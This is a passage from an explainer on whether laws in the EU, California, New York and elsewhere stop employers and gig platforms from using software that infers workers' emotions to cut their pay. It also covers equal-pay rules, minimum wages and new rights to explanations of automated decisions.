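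The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. An earlier version also covered independent contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final version refers only to employees. The law may therefore not protect A if A is self-employed.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as face, voice or way of typing. On that interpretation, an employer may still use software that infers a worker's mood from the words of a chat message.

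The EU's rules for gig work are broader. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bans platforms from using automated systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker. This covers more than biometric data and protects self-employed people too. Platforms also can't use such systems to process data about private conversations, including those between workers. This second ban would cover A's remark about birds if A had made it to a colleague, but it is less clear whether a chat with the platform's own assistant counts as private.

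EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission marked the deadline by urging them to do so quickly and fully. Workers in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait for some of these protections.

The bird platform could arrive at its $13 offer in several ways. The table shows how each restriction would probably apply, assuming it covers A. These are readings of the wording, not court rulings.

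| Restriction | Software detects pleasure in A's voice | Software infers pleasure from A's chat message | Software predicts from past acceptances that A will take $13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's emotion ban | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Platform Work Directive | Banned | Probably banned | Probably allowed |
| California's AB 1883 | Banned | Probably banned | Probably allowed |
| New York's S. 9132, if enacted | Banned | Banned | Banned |
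| Colorado's vetoed bill | Banned | Probably banned | Probably banned |

The emotion bans are weakest against software that only predicts what A will accept. A platform could delete every estimate of enjoyment, train its software on accepted and rejected offers, and still offer $13 to both A and N. An emotion ban might therefore leave the discount in place, even if the platform could no longer argue that A's enjoyment makes up the difference. The Colorado and New York bills avoid this problem by restricting data about workers' behaviour in general.

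### When unequal pay is illegal

Equal-pay laws generally don't require employers to pay everyone the same for the same work, so the gap between A's $13 and a colleague's $19 isn't necessarily illegal. These laws cover pay gaps between men and women and, in some countries, gaps affecting other protected groups. The American Equal Pay Act of 1963, for example, requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work in the same establishment. An employer can defend a gap by showing that it results from seniority, merit, output or any other factor except sex.

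If A is a woman and the colleague is a man, A could bring a claim as an employee. The employer could answer that it pays her less because she enjoys the work, which is a factor other than sex. American courts disagree about whether such a factor has to be related to the job. If both are women, A has no claim under the Act for the same $6 an hour gap.

Discrimination law can also apply when an employer uses the same rule for everyone but the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose 100 women and 100 men identify birds, and the software cuts the pay of 80 of these workers from $19 to $13. If it picks 40 women and 40 men, both groups earn $16.60 on average. If it picks 60 women and 20 men, women average $15.40 and men $17.80. In the second case, the women could have a claim, and the employer would have to justify its pay system. In the first case, neither group has a claim based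 on sex, although each of the 80 workers still loses $6.

SB 947, another of the new California laws, does little to prevent the second pattern. Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026) explains that the law bans employers from using automated decision systems to infer protected traits, but software can pay women less without inferring anyone's sex. SB 947 also stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, but it has no such rule for setting pay.

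A minimum wage limits how far an employer can cut pay, whatever the reason. Wilson Turner Kosmo reports that California's will be $17.40 an hour from January 2027. An employer there that normally paid $19 could then cut an employee's pay by at most $1.60. In San Francisco, where the minimum is already $19.61, even the $19 rate would be illegal. But minimum wages usually don't cover self-employed people, and they do little for people who normally earn far more. An engineer on $90 an hour could lose $30 for enjoying the work and still earn several times the legal minimum.

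### Rights to an explanation

The Platform Work Directive also gives workers the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. An explanation doesn't change A's pay, but it could provide evidence. If a platform said it made a low offer because it inferred that A enjoyed the work, it might be admitting to a breach of the directive's rule on psychological data.

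A new treaty would extend similar rights beyond Europe. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference, the annual assembly of the United Nations' labour agency, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) explains that workers will be able to request written explanations of significant automated decisions. They will also be able to request a review, with human involvement, of certain decisions, such as suspending or refusing to pay them.

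Privacy International's examples of decisions that workers can have reviewed don't include low offers, so A might get an explanation of the offer but not have a person reconsider it. N could ask the platform to correct data that wrongly described N as a bird lover. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and Privacy International finds some of the convention's language on automated decisions vague.

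A platform might try to avoid some of these restrictions by asking workers for consent. The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) argues that consent shouldn't make automated monitoring or decision-making at work lawful, because workers are highly unlikely to be free to refuse. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that members of Parliament removed a call for legislation at the last minute, after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party, and that the Commission was also divided.

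The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act, which could extend some protections from gig work to ordinary employment. It asked unions and employers how to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament had proposed going further by banning the processing of data on workers' emotional, psychological or neurological state and requiring consultation when software affects pay (ITPro, *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems*).

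Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that data protection isn't enough, because an employer can process data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want employees to know which data and criteria shape important decisions, and unions to bargain over the design of the software. An explanation wouldn't guarantee A equal pay, but a union could insist on $19 for everyone who identifies birds.

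It is uncertain how much of this the Commission will adopt. Pape (2026) cautions in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the Commission may not propose new measures in every area it has considered. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.
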